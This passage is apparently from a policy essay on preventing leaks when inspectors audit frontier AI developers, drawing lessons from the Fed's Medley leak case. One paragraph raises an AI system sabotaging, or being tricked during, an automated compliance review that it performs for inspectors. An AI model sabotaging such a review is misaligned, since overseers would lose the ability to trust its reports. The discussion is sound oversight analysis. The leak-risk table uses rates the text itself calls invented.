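The Fed's investigation of the Medley leak was also slow and conducted by insiders, and the Fed withheld its report from the inspector general. A private evaluator has no inspector general. Its managers might have to investigate a colleague even though their organisation could lose future access as a result, while the developer could sue or call the police. Agreeing on who investigates leaks before anyone starts work would prevent some of the arguments that delayed the Fed's inquiry.

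Managers at the Board repeatedly accepted innocent explanations for alerts about departing staff. A developer watching an outside inspector would probably be too suspicious instead. It has little reason to excuse an outsider's odd behaviour, and an allegation of mishandled files would be a convenient way to discredit an inspector who was about to publish bad news. Someone independent of both sides should therefore review serious alerts.

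The Board also let examiners open files on many banks they did not supervise. A testing body could avoid this by giving each developer a separate team and separate storage. Small organisations will find that hard, since they may have only two or three specialists who can assess a particular risk and need them at every developer.

The legal gap is narrower in AI. Prosecutors struggled to treat a regulator's plans as property, but a developer's weights and training methods have obvious commercial value to their owner and relate to a product sold in commerce. Trade-secret law should cover many of them. An inspector who traded shares on a pending finding would probably also break insider-trading law. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty as before if the secret were the government's own plan to delay a model, which looks much like the Medicare rates in *Blaszczak*.

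### Few employers and good memories

An examiner barred from working at one bank can still work at thousands of others, but there are only about five frontier AI developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Barring an AI inspector from working for the inspected company and all its competitors would effectively exclude them from the best-paid part of the profession.

GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* warns that supervisors are especially likely to become too deferential when companies can offer them much higher salaries. The pay gap also gives inspectors a motive to bring valuable confidential information to job interviews. It also means that testing bodies often lose staff, who leave with fresh knowledge.

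What inspectors remember is a bigger problem at AI developers than it was at the Fed. Bansal needed the papers because Goldman wanted the exact wording of the examination framework. A researcher who understands a training method can rebuild it elsewhere from memory, perhaps without being sure which ideas came from the inspection. A court would find it hard to separate stolen knowledge from ordinary expertise.

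AI develops so quickly that many secrets lose their value sooner than a bank examination framework does, which makes waiting periods more effective. If a model leads its competitors for only a few months, much of what an inspector knows about it could be obsolete after a waiting period of six months or a year. Knowledge of a company's long-term research plans or persistent security weaknesses would stay valuable for longer.

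### How the number of inspectors affects the risk

The following rates are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking something in any year, and that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. For *n* people over *t* years, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^(*n* × *t*)

| People with access for five years | Person-years | Chance of at least one leak |
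| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 5% |
| 50 | 250 | 22% |
| 120, or 20 at each of six developers | 600 | 45% |
| 50 posts, with ten people replaced each year | 350 | 30% |

A large enough group is likely to include someone untrustworthy, even when almost everyone in it is trustworthy. Cutting the group from 50 people to 10 reduces the risk of a leak by more than three quarters. Halving each person's chance of leaking, for example through better vetting, would reduce the risk for 50 people from 22% to 12%.

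The last row shows the effect of staff turnover, assuming that people who leave remember what they saw and remain as likely to leak as before. After a few years, a body with 50 posts has many more than 50 people who could leak. This is a drawback of regularly moving inspectors between companies, which is a common way to protect their independence. Each move gives another person a developer's secrets and leaves the inspector who moved knowing the secrets of two competitors.

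The assumption of independence is certainly not exactly right. Gross leaked because Bansal asked him to, and Sweet, Holder and Wada formed a chain. If leaks cluster like this while each person's average risk stays the same, the chance of no leak is higher than in the table, but a leak that occurs is likely to involve more people and more material.

The calculation also leaves out the developer's own staff. If 2,000 employees had the same access and the same 0.1% rate, we would expect ten leaks from them over five years, compared with 0.25 from 50 inspectors. This is the best argument for AI Frontiers' claim that inspection would add little to the existing risk. Employees already change jobs, publish research and share breakthroughs on internal messaging systems, and foreign states can bribe insiders or hack the companies.

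The claim is fairly convincing for training methods at today's level of security. It is weaker for a company that tightly restricts access to its most important research, because inspectors might then be a large share of the people who know about it. It does not apply to the inspectors' own findings and test plans, which the developer's staff should not have.

### How much should inspectors see?

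Reducing access is the obvious way to prevent leaks. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only the permissions their task requires, keeping them away from unrelated work and supervising them. But they also recommend that inspectors get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and that developers be required to give specific reasons for refusing a request. These two aims will often conflict, because inspectors cannot always say in advance what they need.

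Limited access hampered METR's work at OpenAI. The investigators could not question the model involved or get infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Inspectors need some freedom to follow unexpected leads if they are to find problems that the company has missed or hidden. It therefore makes more sense to restrict access to particular secrets, such as complete weights and unrelated training methods, than to keep the whole inspection narrow.

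AI could do some of the inspectors' reading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that an AI system examine a company's code and experiment logs and report only whether they break the rules, so that human inspectors never see the proprietary details. Under the proposal, inspectors would still need to confirm that the right review had taken place and that nobody had tricked the AI system. The system would also have to be one that does not sabotage the review itself. For now, this looks more useful for routine checks than as a replacement for human inspectors.

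### Working on the developer's premises

Letting inspectors view material only at the company's offices has wide support. Remote testers may need credentials that travel over the internet, and an attacker who steals them could reach the model. At the company, inspectors can use its devices in a locked room without taking anything away. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* recommends this for any work that needs access to a model's internal workings. Patent lawsuits offer a good precedent, since experts in those cases read the other side's source code on a secured computer and every visit is logged.

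The arrangement protects files much better than it protects ideas, because an inspector who spends months in the building will overhear conversations and see projects unrelated to the inspection. Charnock and colleagues concede that this makes embedded work riskier for intellectual property in some respects. Embedding inspectors is still probably the right choice where they need access to weights, because losing the weights could do the most harm and a locked room protects them well.

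Logging which records inspectors open would help to reconstruct a leak, which the Fed struggled to do. But a developer that sees in the logs that an inspector has read the records of one failed experiment can guess what the next report will say, and may fix or hide the evidence first. Employees may also stop talking to inspectors if managers can see who met whom. It would be better for an independent custodian to keep the detailed logs and release them only when there is a specific reason to suspect a leak.

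The same objection applies to having the company's lawyers review inspectors' notes before the notes leave the building. The lawyers can remove trade secrets, but they also see every criticism while it is still in draft.

### How long should inspectors wait before changing jobs?

Wills lists a waiting period of several years among the possible protections against supervisors becoming too close to the companies. This would work well against leaks from memory, since few technical secrets in AI stay valuable that long. But it would also deter many of the people best able to do the job. A 28-year-old researcher who accepts three years away from every leading developer could return with outdated skills.

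Paying inspectors during the wait after they leave would make it fairer, but the payments would need funding. If ten people left CAISSI each year and each received $300,000 for a year without work, the total would be $3 million, almost a third of the centre's budget. The $300,000 is an invented figure, but not an extravagant one for this field. Developers could fund the payments through a common fee, so that no inspector's income would depend on one company.

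A waiting period in a private evaluator's employment contracts might also fail in court, because California, where METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from taking another job. Keeping the person employed and paid through a long notice period is probably safer, and a law that specifically covers AI inspectors would be safer still.

A waiting period of six months to a year before joining the inspected company or a direct competitor seems a reasonable starting point for inspectors who saw important technical secrets. Others could move sooner if they stayed off related projects for a while. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators under firm restrictions might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who can often go straight to a competitor.

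### Government inspectors or private auditors?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for a range of private auditors, commercial and nonprofit, so that the public does not have to rely on companies to assess themselves or on government to have all the necessary skill. In comments on a proposed framework, the Institute for Security and Technology replies that a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent because there are so few developers.

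Clear duties and criminal penalties give government an advantage in preventing leaks. But a federal tester's findings may influence whether a model can be released, which makes those findings more valuable to investors, and CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House means that more people may see them. Private auditors can pay better and so keep their staff longer, but commercial ones have other clients to please. Using both would provide a check on each, but it would also give more people access to confidential information.

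### When secrecy protects the wrong things

Companies cooperate more readily when they trust inspectors to keep their secrets, but confidentiality can also hide a poor inspection or one that found something embarrassing. In September 2026 ARI (2026) and other groups objected to a confidential process and urged President Trump to publish the framework under which the government gets early access to new models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them. By then, CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

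Publishing the framework's rules seems unlikely to expose any developer's trade secrets. Outsiders need those rules to judge whether the government treats companies equally and whether its testers are allowed to take jobs at those companies.

Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details from a report before publication, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would have the evaluator state whether the cuts affect its conclusions. They also mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such clauses might persuade hesitant companies to take part, but a company would have the most reason to use one when the public most needed the report.

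Prompt publication would also make some leaks pointless. From 1994, when the Fed began publishing its rate decisions promptly, there was little reason to leak a decision it had already made. An AI inspector's finding about a released model could have a fixed publication date, with a short delay only for flaws the developer still has to fix.
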